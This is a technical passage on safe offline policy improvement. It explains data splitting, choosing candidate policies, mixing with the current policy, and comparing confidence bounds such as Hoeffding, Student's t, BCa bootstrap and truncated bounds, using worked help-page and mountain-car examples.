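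Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, studied policies that treat everyone whose score reaches some cutoff, such as showing an advertisement to people with a high predicted response. They keep the 20/80 split. They argue that a cutoff chosen on a fifth of the data is unstable and tends to look more likely to pass the safety test than it is. Their method therefore starts with the cutoff that seems most likely to pass, then considers cutoffs with larger estimated gains and adds each one only if the whole set of cutoffs still looks likely to pass.

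Two neighbouring cutoffs treat almost the same people, so their estimates rise and fall together, and dividing δ equally between them would make the margin wider than necessary. The method instead estimates the correlations from the test split, simulates many sets of correlated normal errors, and finds the margin at which all the lower bounds hold together with the required probability. At δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.64 standard errors for one candidate, 2.32 for five with independent estimates, and 1.64 for five with perfectly correlated estimates. If several cutoffs pass, the method picks the one with the best estimate on the full data set, including the training split. As with the union bound, this is safe because the bounds hold for all the candidates at once.

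Cho and colleagues compared their methods with the 2015 algorithm, which they adapted to test the difference from the current policy. They used two synthetic problems and data from a French experiment with 33,797 job seekers, where the cutoff was an age. At a permitted failure rate of 5%, their methods passed a new policy more than twice as often as the t-test version of the 2015 algorithm on the synthetic problems and 50% more often on the French data. The version based on a Hoeffding-type concentration inequality never passed a new policy, although at least half of the cutoffs were improvements.

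Part of that gain comes from a more precise estimator and a better rule for choosing the cutoff, rather than from testing several candidates. Even a version of the method that tests a single cutoff more than doubled the pass rate on the synthetic problems. The guarantee is weaker than Hoeffding's because it holds only in the limit of large samples.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler version. Its algorithm learns policies that can abstain for some people, who then get whatever the current policy would give them. A larger bonus for abstaining makes a policy more cautious. Five values of the bonus produce five candidates, from the least to the most cautious, and the algorithm tests each on the test split at δ/5 and returns the first that passes. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, the rate of harmful changes stayed at or below 5%. With 1,000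 or more records, the algorithm found improvements more often than the methods it was compared with, which included two versions of the 2015 method. With 500 or fewer, testing only the policy with the highest estimate worked better.

A more general recipe comes from *Learn then Test* (2021), which concerns the settings of any predictive algorithm. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) lays out its steps for a loss between 0 and 1 that should stay below a limit α (here a limit on risk, not the mixing parameter):

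1. For each setting, assume as the null hypothesis that its true average loss is at least α.
2. Compute its average loss on m held-out records.
3. Convert this into a p-value, a measure of how surprising so low a loss would be if the null hypothesis were true. With Hoeffding's inequality, p = exp(−2m(α − average loss)²) when the average is below α, and 1 otherwise.
4. Apply a correction for multiple tests that keeps the chance of even one false rejection at or below δ, and return every setting whose null hypothesis is rejected.

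With a limit α of 0.10 and 800 records, a setting with an average loss of 0.05 has a p-value of e⁻⁴, or 0.018. It would pass if tested alone at δ = 0.05, but fail if it were one of five settings each tested at δ/5 = 0.01. A setting with an average loss of 0.04 has a p-value of 0.003 and passes either way. For a single setting, this test is equivalent to the Seldonian safety test, because p ≤ δ exactly when Hoeffding's upper bound on the loss is at most α. The NeurIPS tutorial *From Tuning to Guarantees* describes extensions that handle several objectives or limit a quantile of the loss instead of its average.

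*Fixed-sequence testing* corrects for testing several candidates without making each test stricter, and it works well if the analyst can guess a good order. She ranks the candidates using the training split, tests them in that order at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. An error can occur only if the first unacceptable policy in the ranking passes its test. The ranking determines which policy that is before testing begins, and it is tested at most once, so the probability of an error is at most δ however long the list is. However, if the first candidate fails, the others are never tested. A cautious company might rank cutoffs from the smallest change to the largest.

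Even without a good order, extra tests require fairly little extra data when the candidates are clearly acceptable. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculated how many records it takes to show that an error rate is below 10% when it is really 5%, with an 80% chance of success. Dividing the permitted failure rate among 1, 5, 50 and 500 tests requires 179, 287, 450 and 600 records per test, respectively. In their problem each test covers a separate group of cases and needs its own records, whereas candidate policies can share one test split. A thin margin increases the requirement much more. With 50 tests, it rises from 450 records per test to 13,407 if the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%.

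### Rules for making the split

The proof assumes that the two splits are independent, and it's easy to break that assumption by accident.

The steps of an episode depend on one another. If the first half of a patient's day is in the training split and the second half is in the test split, the candidate policy can benefit from what happened that morning. The 2015 algorithm by Thomas and colleagues therefore assigns each complete trajectory to one split or the other.

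The analyst should assign people, not visits, to the splits and treat each person as one data point in the safety test. A visitor who returns ten times is likely to behave in much the same way each time. If five of those visits go to each split, a policy fitted to that visitor's habits will look better in the test than it would with new visitors. Counting visits separately when computing the bound would also treat ten related visits as ten independent pieces of evidence. When the guarantee is about a single patient, as in the diabetes simulation, the natural unit is the day.

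The same rule applies to other kinds of related records. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains language models on pairs of responses to a prompt, and some prompts occur in more than one pair. It removes every training pair whose prompt also appears in the validation or test data. For one model this left 10,649 of 10,931 pairs, so little data was lost. The later section on failures covers other leaks between splits that are harder to spot.

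The analyst should choose the ratio, draw the split at random and record it before looking at any outcomes. *SNPL* (2025) uses for comparison a data-splitting method that sets the training fraction in advance and goes back to the current policy if any of several outcomes fails its test. An analyst who tries ten random splits and reports the one that passes has run ten tests, and the failure rate can be as high as 10δ. The analyst must also settle the number of candidates, their order if it matters, and the type of bound before opening the test split.

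## Choosing a candidate that is likely to pass

The guarantee holds whether the candidate comes from a standard learning algorithm or a consultant's guess. But a badly chosen candidate will usually fail the safety test, and the company then has no new policy and has used up its test data.

Thomas points out that the policies with the highest estimated performance on the training split, including those that standard learning algorithms produce, do not necessarily have the highest lower bounds. Suppose the training split holds 200 trajectories, the test split holds 800 and the baseline is 0.5. The table compares three candidates, using a normal approximation at δ = 0.05. The last column assumes that the training estimates are exact.

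| Candidate | Estimated performance | Standard deviation of weighted returns | Predicted lower bound | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.70 | 6.00 | 0.35 | 24% |
| Moderate | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 92% |
| Cautious | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 88% |

The bold policy differs so much from the policy in use that a few trajectories have very large importance weights, which makes its estimate noisy. A learner that chooses by estimated performance alone would pick it, and about three times out of four the company would get NSF. The moderate policy is a much better candidate, even if the bold one would actually perform better.

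### The candidate objective

In their 2015 paper, Thomas and colleagues build the safety test into the search. They give each policy π the score

f(π) = ρ̂(π) if Lₘ(π) ≥ ρ₋, and f(π) = Lₘ(π) otherwise

Here ρ̂(π) is the predicted performance, ρ₋ is the baseline, and Lₘ(π) is a prediction of the lower bound that the safety test will compute from its m trajectories. The algorithm computes both predictions from the training split and submits the policy with the highest score.

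In the table, the bold policy scores 0.35, the moderate one 0.60 and the cautious one 0.56, so the algorithm chooses the moderate policy. An estimate of performance normally lies above its lower bound, so a policy predicted to pass scores above the baseline, and one predicted to fail scores below it. If every policy looks likely to fail, the search can still rank them by predicted bound, and it submits the one with the highest.

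This works because performance and its lower bound are on the same scale. When the constraint concerns something else, such as complaints, the search needs a different score for policies that look likely to fail. The code in UMass Amherst's *Candidate Selection* gives these policies a score of −100,000, minus the predicted upper bound on each constraint that looks likely to fail. The large negative number ranks them below every policy that looks likely to pass. Subtracting the bounds steers the search toward policies that are closer to passing, since all the policies that look likely to fail would otherwise have the same score.

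The search can use any general-purpose optimiser. The 2015 experiments used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that repeatedly samples new policies around the best ones so far. The UMass tutorial, which fits a regression line instead of a policy, uses Powell's method and starts from the ordinary least-squares fit.

### Predicting the bound

The prediction combines the average and the spread of the training data with the size of the test split. For a bound based on Student's t-test, it is

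Lₘ(π) = X̄ − t × σ / √m

where X̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the weighted returns in the training split, and t is about 1.65 when δ = 0.05 and m is large. The bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data, needs a similar change. The algorithm draws m trajectories for each resample, however many the training split holds.

For "always A" on the help pages, with 200 training records and 800 test records, the predicted bound is 0.6 − 1.65 × 0.92 / √800, or about 0.547. An analyst who used the size of the training split by mistake would get 0.493 and expect the candidate to fail, although it has a 92% chance of passing.

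The t-test-based regression algorithms in the 2019 paper by Thomas and colleagues double the margin in this prediction, but not in the safety test. The doubling is meant to avoid the frequent NSFs that an optimistic prediction can cause. UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* calls it "a hack" and explains that the search's predictions tend to be overconfident when the objective and the constraint conflict, probably because the search overfits the training split.

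When the objective conflicts with the constraint, the search ends at a candidate that is only just predicted to pass. In the grade-prediction problem, the most accurate model had a large gap between men and women, and narrowing the gap reduced accuracy. The search therefore narrows it only until the predicted bound meets the limit. If the training estimates are exactly right, a candidate at that point passes the real test only half the time, because the test result is as likely to fall over the limit as under it. Under the same assumption, doubling the margin puts the candidate twice as far from the limit, and it passes 95% of the time at δ = 0.05.

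Because training estimates are noisy, the 95% chance of passing falls to about 77% with a 20/80 split, assuming no prior reason to think the candidate better or worse than it looks. It falls further if the search has selected policies whose estimates are high by chance. In plain policy improvement, the objective and the constraint both reward high performance, so the search is less likely to stop near the limit. The 2015 algorithm uses the ordinary margin.

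Doubling can steer the search away from good candidates. With a 20/80 split, it has the same effect as predicting the bound from the size of the training split, so the predicted bound for "always A" is again 0.493. The company might still submit "always A", but only if no other policy looked likely to pass.

### How the search overfits

The 2015 paper reports that when the training split is small, the search finds a policy that it predicts will perform exceptionally well and pass the test easily, but the policy then fails the test.

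In a longer version of the help-page example, each visitor has ten questions. For each question, the site shows version A or B with probability 0.5 each, and the return is the share of questions solved. As before, A solves 60% of questions and B solves 40%. A policy can choose the version separately for each question.

A training split of 200 visits will probably include one in which the visitor solved at least nine of the ten questions by luck. A candidate policy could always repeat the sequence of versions from a visit with nine solved. The old policy had a 1/1,024 probability of producing that sequence, so the visit gets a weight of 1,024. If no other visit has the same sequence, all the others get a weight of zero. The average weighted return is then 1,024 × 0.9 / 200, or about 4.6, even though the actual return can't exceed 1. The standard deviation is also large, but the predicted bound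 for 800 test visits is still 0.81, far above the baseline of 0.5.

The policy's true performance is between 0.4 and 0.6, depending on how many times A appears in the sequence. It will almost certainly fail the test, because it would need four or five matching visits in the test split and the expected number is less than one. Nearly half the time there would be none, and the estimate would be zero.

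Doubling the margin would expose this policy, but it doesn't solve the general problem. Suppose the search compares 1,000 unrelated policies, all exactly as good as the baseline, with normally distributed estimates. With 200 training and 800 test records, the highest training estimate will on average be almost four test margins above the baseline, but the policy it belongs to will pass the test only 5% of the time.

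Importance sampling also allows a less obvious kind of overfitting, which Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, call "propensity overfitting". Suppose a hospital's log includes some very sick patients who did badly under every treatment they received. If a policy assigns these patients only treatments that none of them received, importance sampling gives their records a weight of zero. The estimate of the policy's performance then leaves them out, even though the policy cannot change who arrives at the hospital.

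How much this helps the policy depends on the estimator. *Weighted importance sampling* divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. This makes the estimate less noisy but slightly biased, and records with zero weight don't affect it. In an example by Liu and colleagues, the best possible policy earns 1 in half of all situations and −1 in the other half, for an average of 0. With little data, the search can find a policy with an estimated average of 1, because that policy avoids every logged action that went badly.

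Liu and colleagues argue that a held-out split often fails to expose such a policy, because the same avoidance can raise the same kind of estimate there. But with ordinary importance sampling and returns between 0 and 1, a record with zero weight counts as the worst possible return, so avoidance doesn't raise the estimate. The 2015 algorithm uses weighted importance sampling to predict performance but ordinary importance sampling for the bound. Avoidance can therefore make the algorithm choose the wrong candidate, but it doesn't help a candidate pass the test.

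### Mixing the candidate with the policy in use

To limit overfitting, Thomas and colleagues restrict how far the candidate may move from an initial policy π₀, usually the one in use. If several policies produced the log, Thomas suggests a π₀ that chooses every action with equal probability. The search considers only mixtures of the form

μ(a|s) = α π(a|s) + (1 − α) π₀(a|s)

where π can be any policy and the mixing parameter α lies between 0 and 1. If π₀ takes an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixture's probability is 0.2 + 0.5 × π(a|s). It is 0.2 if π never takes the action and 0.7 if π always does.

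Mixing also limits the importance weights. When two actions are equally likely under the old policy, the largest weight is (0.5 + 0.5α)/0.5, or 1 + α, for a single step and (1 + α)¹⁰ over ten steps. The table shows the effect on "always A" in the example with ten questions per visit, using the paired test of the difference from the policy in use.

| α | Largest weight | True gain | Standard deviation of the paired difference | Test visits at which the candidate just passes |
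|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.10 | 19.8 | about 106,000 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 0.05 | 1.73 | about 3,200 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 0.02 | 0.39 | about 1,000 |

Reducing α from 1 to 0.2 cuts the gain to a fifth but the noise to about a fiftieth, so a small change is much easier to verify than a large one. With 1,000 test visits, a company might be able to prove a gain of 0.02 from the small change but have no chance of proving a gain of 0.10 from the large one.

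A small α also makes it harder for the search to exploit luck. The visit with nine solved questions added 4.6 to the average weighted return when α was 1, but it can add at most 0.26 when α is 0.5 and 0.03 when α is 0.2. However, with a small α the company gives up most of the possible improvement, at least until it can repeat the procedure from the new policy.

### Why mixing does not help with one-step decisions

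In the original help-page problem, with one decision per visit, mixing makes the candidate no more likely to pass the paired test. If w is the importance weight of π, the weight of the mixture is αw + (1 − α), so

(mixture's weight − 1) × R = α(w − 1)R

Every record's paired difference shrinks by the same factor, and so do the average and the standard deviation. With 1,000 visits and α = 1, "always A" has an estimated gain of 0.1 and a lower bound of 0.064. Reducing α to 0.5 halves these to 0.05 and 0.032. The bound is therefore above zero at α = 0.5 exactly when it is above zero at α = 1.

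Mixing doesn't reduce overfitting here either, because it shrinks every policy's estimated gain by the same factor and so doesn't change the ranking of the policies. It does reduce the harm when a bad candidate passes. If π is 0.02 worse than the policy in use, a half-and-half mixture of the two is 0.01 worse.

Mixing makes a good one-step candidate less likely to pass when the baseline is fixed. The gain again halves at α = 0.5, but the standard deviation of the weighted returns falls only from 0.92 to 0.65. "Always A" needs about 230 visits to just pass, and the mixture needs about 460. For one-step decisions, a company with a good candidate should therefore submit it unmixed unless it wants to limit the harm from a mistake.

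### Choosing α by cross-validation

The right α depends on the problem and the amount of data, so the 2015 algorithm chooses it by *k-fold cross-validation*, a standard way to check how well a fitted model works on data it has not seen:

1. Divide the training split into k parts, called folds, of about equal size.
2. Pick a value of α and set one fold aside.
3. Using the other k − 1 folds, find the policy π whose mixture with π₀ has the highest score f.
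4. Compute the score of that mixture on the fold set aside, still predicting the bound for a test split of size m.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until each fold has been the one set aside, and average the k scores.
6. Do the same for other values of α, and keep the α with the highest average.
7. With that α, search again on the whole training split, and submit the resulting mixture as the candidate.

Thomas and colleagues set the number of folds, k, to 20 or half the number of training trajectories, whichever is smaller. A training split of 200 trajectories gives 20 folds of 10, and a split of 30 gives 15 folds of 2.

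The method works because a lucky estimate rarely recurs on new data. The policy that copied one visitor's sequence of ten versions looked excellent on the visits that produced it. A separate fold of 10 visits has about a 1% chance of containing the same sequence, so the policy's score there will nearly always be zero. A mixture with α = 0.2 gives some weight to every visit, so its score won't drop to zero for this reason.

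Cross-validation takes much more computing than the plain method. Trying ten values of α with 20 folds takes 200 searches plus a final one, instead of a single search. The 2019 paper describes the candidate search, even without cross-validation, as the main computational bottleneck and a possible problem for very large data sets.

In Thomas's experiments, cross-validation helped most when data were scarce or the bound was strict. On the mountain car problem with the strictest bound, an improvement required 400 trajectories with cross-validation and 900 without it. On a small grid-navigation problem with 700 trajectories, cross-validation greatly improved the results with the strict bound but made them slightly worse with the bootstrap bound. According to Thomas, overfitting was no longer a problem with that much data, and cross-validation sometimes restricted the search more than necessary.

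Thomas and colleagues stopped using cross-validation once the repeated version of their procedure had accepted its first new policy. Continuing to use it increased the running time significantly and barely improved performance. On the advertising problem, Thomas didn't run it with more than 30,000 trajectories because it took too long. So it makes sense to use cross-validation for a first improvement from a small log of long trajectories, and to skip it when data are plentiful.

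### Letting the limit vary by situation

The same α applies in every situation, although a log usually has plenty of data about some situations and very little about others. Later methods often allow larger changes in situations with more data.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) introduced one such method, SPIBB. As *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) explains, SPIBB leaves an action's probability unchanged wherever the log has too few examples of it, and shifts the remaining probability towards the best of the other actions. Suppose a hospital gives treatments A, B and C to 50%, 40% and 10% of one kind of patient, but has few records of C. SPIBB would keep C at 10% and give the other 90% to whichever of A and B looks better. SPIBB's own guarantee allows a small loss of performance and doesn't need a test split. It relies on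 counting how often each action occurs in each situation, so it suits problems with a limited number of distinct situations. A company with a more complicated problem could still use the idea to propose a candidate.

The abstaining policies of Sawarni and colleagues work similarly, since abstaining for some people is equivalent to setting α to 0 for them and to 1 for everyone else.

Liu and colleagues allow an action only if the log contains it in the same situation or a sufficiently similar one. This stops the policy from avoiding every bad outcome by choosing actions that nobody tried. They tested the restriction in a simulation of chemotherapy over 30 months, with 1,000 training episodes and 1,000 validation episodes. On a scale where random treatment scores 0 and the best known policy 100, their method reached 96. A similar method without the restriction reached 77, and its validation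 estimates were about 16 points too high. A method that required each action to have a minimum probability under the behaviour policy also reached 77, and its estimates were too high by about as much.

These averages come from only five runs, and the two weaker methods had standard errors of about 14 points, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Liu and colleagues also tested the methods on records of 14,971 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Their method again had the highest estimated performance, but nobody has treated patients with these policies, so the figures are themselves importance-sampling estimates.

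### Limiting the divergence

Other methods limit the average divergence between the new and old policies' action probabilities. *Latent-Variable Advantage-Weighted Policy Optimization for Offline RL* (2022) states the problem as maximising the average *advantage*, A(s,a), while keeping the divergence below some limit ε. The advantage is how much better an action is than what the old policy would achieve on average in that situation. If the measure of divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best policy has the form

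π(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) × exp( A(s,a)/λ )

where a larger λ keeps the policy closer to the old one. On the help pages, the advantage is 0.1 for A and −0.1 for B. With λ = 0.1, A becomes e² times as likely as B, so the new policy shows it 88% of the time. An action that the old policy never took still has a probability of zero, whereas a mixture could give it a probability of up to α.

*Behavior Constraining in Weight Space for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and colleagues, 2021) constrains the policy's weights instead of its action probabilities. It therefore doesn't need the separate model of the old policy that most methods of this kind train.

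Staying close to the old policy is a drawback when that policy was poor. *Keep Doing What Worked* (2020) notes that pulling the new policy towards the logged behaviour discourages untried actions but may prevent improvement. Its method therefore pulls the policy towards a model of only the logged actions that turned out well.

None of these divergence limits guarantees that the new policy is no worse, because even a small change can be harmful. They are used to propose a candidate, which must still pass the safety test to be accepted. A company could choose ε or λ by cross-validation, as the 2015 algorithm chooses α.

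### Testing a range of mixtures

Some researchers choose α on the test split instead. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* compares its method with a version of the 2015 method that learns one policy, mixes it with the baseline policy in steps of 0.1, and returns the mixture with the highest lower bound on the test split. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) goes further by combining ten values of α with four ways of splitting the data.

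This takes less computation than cross-validation, but it brings back the multiple comparisons problem. For one-step decisions and the paired test, mixtures that come from the same policy all pass or fail together, so the problem disappears. With long trajectories, one test can give a wrong result when another doesn't, and with several splits the underlying policies differ too. If each of 40 combinations is tested separately at level δ, the union bound only limits the failure rate to 40δ.

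*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) deals with this by computing lower bounds that hold for all its candidates at once. Its candidates are language models that generate N responses and return the highest-scoring one. N = 1 is the original model. No response can become more than N times as likely as it was under that model, so N limits the importance weights much as α does. The method picks the N with the highest lower bound on its improvement, or N = 1 if no bound is positive. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) also trains one candidate for each value of a setting and uses the validation data to choose among them.

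If a company can try policies out, it can raise α gradually instead of choosing it from logged data. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) starts at α = 0, with a policy already known to meet the constraints, and shifts probability towards a better but possibly unsafe policy as data from each interaction comes in.

Prinster and colleagues write that their method can make a third party's unsafe policy safe to deploy by rejecting some of its proposed actions, and that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate an existing policy in this way. The safety test can only accept or refuse a candidate, but the candidate search can partly achieve the same effect by mixing the unsafe policy with the current one. Suppose 2% of visits to the help page now lead to a complaint, the company will tolerate 5%, and a vendor's policy would produce 10%. With one decision per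 visit, a mixture that follows the vendor's policy with probability α produces complaints on 2 + 8α per cent of visits, so any α up to 0.375 meets the limit. The company can use the training split to choose an α somewhat below that, then submit the mixture to the safety test. If the company required that complaints not rise at all, α would have to be 0.

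## Running the safety test

The safety test has three steps:

1. For each test trajectory, multiply the return by the importance weight. With m trajectories this gives m numbers, X₁ to Xₘ, and the expected value of each is the candidate's performance.
2. Compute a lower confidence bound from these numbers.
3. Return the candidate if the bound is at least as high as the baseline, and NSF otherwise.

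Researchers call the first two steps *high-confidence off-policy evaluation* because the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated. The choice of bound in step 2 largely determines how often a good candidate passes.

### Why long episodes make Hoeffding's bound useless

In most long trajectories, the old policy took many actions that the new one would rarely take, so the importance weight is close to zero. In a few, the ratio at nearly every step is above 1, so the weight, which is the product of these ratios, is very large. The average of the weighted returns must still equal the new policy's performance, which is at most 1, so their distribution has a heavy upper tail, with many values near zero and a few very large ones.

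Even moderate ratios can cause this. In the mountain car example, the largest ratio at any one step was about 2.9, but the product over 20 steps can reach 2.9²⁰, or 1.8 billion. Hoeffding's margin is proportional to this maximum, so reducing the margin to 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ trajectories.

In their 2015 paper on off-policy evaluation, Thomas and colleagues compared four bounds on the mountain car trajectories, whose weighted returns averaged 0.191.

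| Bound | How large values affect it | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Margin grows with the largest possible value divided by √n | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Margin uses the sample variance, plus a term that grows with the largest possible value divided by n | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Margin depends on the largest observed value | 0.055 |
| Truncated | Margin depends on a cap that the analyst chooses | 0.154 |

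Anderson's inequality also requires all the values to come from the same distribution, so it can't be used on logs from several behaviour policies. The researchers' own truncated bound doesn't have this restriction.

### The truncated bound

The truncated bound replaces every value above a threshold c with c itself, so Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c). Capping can only lower the expected value, so a valid lower bound on the mean of the capped values is also a valid lower bound on the candidate's performance. The capped values lie between 0 and c, which means that c can take the place of the enormous theoretical maximum in the empirical Bernstein inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ,

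ρ(π) ≥ Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1)) − √( 2 ln(2/δ) s² / m )

where Ȳ and s² are the mean and variance of the capped values.

Setting c too high makes the middle term large, as a wide range would, while setting it too low lowers the average too much. For the mountain car data, the best threshold was around 100, so the cap affected only the most extreme trajectories.

The inequality holds only if the threshold c doesn't depend on the values used to compute the bound. Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside 1/20 of the test trajectories, use them to predict the bound for different thresholds, and pick the c with the highest predicted bound. They then compute the actual bound from the other 19/20. They call this method of choosing c ad hoc, and chose the 1/20 share based on preliminary experiments.

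Besides a fixed threshold, the bound assumes only that the values are independent and nonnegative, with expected values no higher than the candidate's performance. It therefore remains valid when actions are missing from the log, since that makes the estimate too low on average. The paired differences from earlier, (w − 1)R, can be negative but never fall below −1, so an analyst can add 1 to each, compute the bound and subtract 1 from the result.

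The analyst can also fix a performance level and solve the formula for the confidence that the candidate reaches it, rather than fixing δ and solving for the bound. Thomas and colleagues plot this confidence for every performance level, so a decision-maker can see how likely a small loss or a large gain is, given the data. The plot is useful for explaining a decision, but not for choosing δ.

### Student's t-test

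The Student's t-test bound uses the same formula as the prediction in the candidate search, X̄ − t × σ / √m, but X̄ and σ are now the mean and standard deviation of the m test values. The multiplier t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The formula doesn't include the largest possible value, so a long episode loosens the bound only if it makes the observed values vary more.

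The t-test assumes that the average X̄ is normally distributed. By the central limit theorem, this is approximately true when X̄ is the average of many independent values with finite variance, even if the values themselves aren't normally distributed. The number needed depends on how skewed the values are. A few dozen are often enough for symmetric data, but weighted returns from long episodes may need far more than is practical to collect.

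### The BCa bootstrap

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1987, adjusts the ordinary bootstrap for skew. Thomas and colleagues use it as follows:

1. Draw m values at random from X₁ to Xₘ, with replacement, and average them. Repeat this 2,000 times and sort the averages.
2. Find the share of these averages that lie below X̄, and convert it to a normal quantile z₀. If the share is one half, z₀ is 0.
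3. Leave out each Xᵢ in turn and compute the mean yᵢ of the rest. With ȳ as the average of the yᵢ, the "acceleration" is a = Σ(ȳ − yᵢ)³ / (6 [Σ(ȳ − yᵢ)²]^(3/2)), which measures skew.
4. With z = 1.645 for δ = 0.05, compute p = Φ( z₀ + (z₀ − z) / (1 − a(z₀ − z)) ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The lower bound is the value below which a share p of the sorted averages lie.

When z₀ and a are both 0, p is 0.05 and the method takes the fifth percentile of the averages. When the distribution has a long upper tail, z₀ and a are usually positive, so the method takes a higher percentile and the bound rises.

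The BCa method assumes that the sample resembles the distribution it came from. This is approximately true for large samples, but resampling cannot produce a value that never occurred in the data. A rare trajectory with a huge weight has no effect on the bound if it isn't in the test split.

### How often each bound is too high

In the 2015 paper on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues tested the three bounds on samples from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, which has a mean of 100 and a heavy upper tail. They varied the sample size from 20 to 2,000 and computed 95% lower bounds in 100,000 trials at each size. They counted an error when a bound exceeded the true mean, which should happen in at most 5% of trials.

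The truncated bound made no errors at any sample size. The t-test's error rate was below the allowed level when samples were small and approached 5% as they grew. The BCa bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% throughout.

A method with no errors in 100,000 trials has an error rate far below the permitted 5%, and this extra caution makes it reject more good candidates. The BCa bootstrap has an error rate of about 5%, so it rejects the fewest good candidates of the three methods on these data. However, this gamma distribution has a skewness of only 1.4, while the weighted returns for "always A" in the help-page example with ten questions per visit have a skewness of about 32. The simulation is therefore good evidence about short episodes and mixtures close to the old policy, but provides little evidence about candidates that differ greatly from the old policy over many steps.

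The researchers also measured the error rate of their whole procedure. It was zero on the grid-navigation and advertising problems and below 0.6% on mountain car, whichever bound they used. The false assumptions behind the t-test and the bootstrap therefore did no visible harm in those problems.

### The help-page test with 800 visits

Suppose the company has kept 800 visits for the safety test, the baseline is 0.5 and δ is 0.05. The candidate is "always A", whose true performance is 0.6. Its weighted returns are 0 or 2, with a standard deviation of 0.92, so the standard error of their average over 800 visits is 0.92/√800, or 0.0324.

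With the t-test, the margin is 1.65 × 0.0324 = 0.053, so the candidate passes if its average is at least 0.553. This threshold is 0.047, or 1.44 standard errors, below the true value, and a normally distributed average exceeds it about 92% of the time. Hoeffding's margin is 0.087, as in the earlier table of splits. For the truncated bound with c = 2, the two terms are 0.022 and 0.088.

| Bound | Average needed to pass | Chance that "always A" passes | Chance that a policy with performance exactly 0.5 passes |
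|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 0.553 | 92% | 5% |
| Hoeffding | 0.587 | 66% | 0.3% |
| Truncated, c = 2 | 0.610 | 38% | under 0.1% |

The truncated bound, which did well on mountain car, comes last here. Its advantages are that it avoids a huge range and adapts to a small variance, but for the help pages the range is only 2 and the standard deviation is close to 1, the largest possible for that range. The bound also uses ln(2/δ) where Hoeffding's uses ln(1/δ). A threshold below 2 wouldn't help, because it would shrink the whole bound in proportion. If the company used 1/20 of the test visits to choose c, the chance of passing would fall to about 34%.

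The BCa bootstrap needs almost the same average as the t-test to accept the candidate, since the average of 800 such values is nearly normal. In this example the company can get the t-test's result without assuming the average is normal. Each weighted return is either 0 or 2, so the number of 2s follows a binomial distribution, and an exact binomial test accepts the candidate if at least 221 of the 800 values are 2s, which is an average of 0.5525. This works only because the old policy tossed a fair coin and the return is 0 or 1. It is still worth looking for such structure before accepting a bound that rejects a good policy a third of the time.

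### Why the t-test can be too lenient about harm

When data have a long upper tail, the sample average and standard deviation tend to err in the same direction. Both are too low if the sample misses the tail. If the sample includes several extreme values, the average is too high, but the standard deviation is also large, so the t-test subtracts a wide margin. As a result, the lower bound is rarely too high.

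An upper bound, by contrast, errs too often, because when the sample misses the tail, the average is too low and the margin added to it is too narrow. For 20 draws from the gamma distribution above, the Edgeworth expansion, a standard correction for skew, gives error rates of roughly 1.5% for the lower bound and 8.5% for the upper bound, although both are nominally 5%. With 2,000 draws, the rates are about 4.7% and 5.3%.

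The effect is much greater in the version of the help pages with ten questions per visit, where only one visit in 1,024 matches "always A". To pass the t-test against a baseline of 0.5, the candidate needs about four matching visits among 800, which happens less than 1% of the time, so the test is very conservative here. Thomas and colleagues warn that this tendency to be conservative "is not a real guarantee", since the t-test's error rate exceeds δ for some distributions.

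Suppose the company uses the same 800 visits to check that "always A" doesn't cause too many complaints. It weights each complaint and uses a t-test to compute an upper bound on the complaint rate. Nearly half the time, no visit matches the candidate. All the weighted complaints are then zero, so their standard deviation and the upper bound are also zero, and the candidate passes even if every visitor would complain.

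The company can fix this by weighting the visits *without* a complaint, computing a lower bound on their share and subtracting it from 1. If no visit matches, the lower bound is 0, so the upper bound on complaints is 100% and the candidate fails. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls this the "mirroring trick" and traces its use with logged data to Thomas and colleagues (2015). For a paired test, the company can use (w − 1) for each visit without a complaint and 0 for the others. The expected value of this score is the fall in the complaint rate, and the candidate passes if a lower bound on it is at least zero.

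Mirroring doesn't help when the harm itself is rare. Suppose a candidate can be tried out safely, so no weights are needed, and it causes harm in 0.1% of cases while the limit is 0.05%. A test of 800 cases has a 45% chance of containing no harm. The average and standard deviation are then both zero, so the t-test accepts the candidate. The t-test's failure rate is therefore 45% instead of 5%. After 800 harmless cases, Hoeffding's upper bound is 4.3% and an exact binomial bound is 0.37%. Both are above the 0.05% limit, so a test using either bound would correctly reject the candidate.

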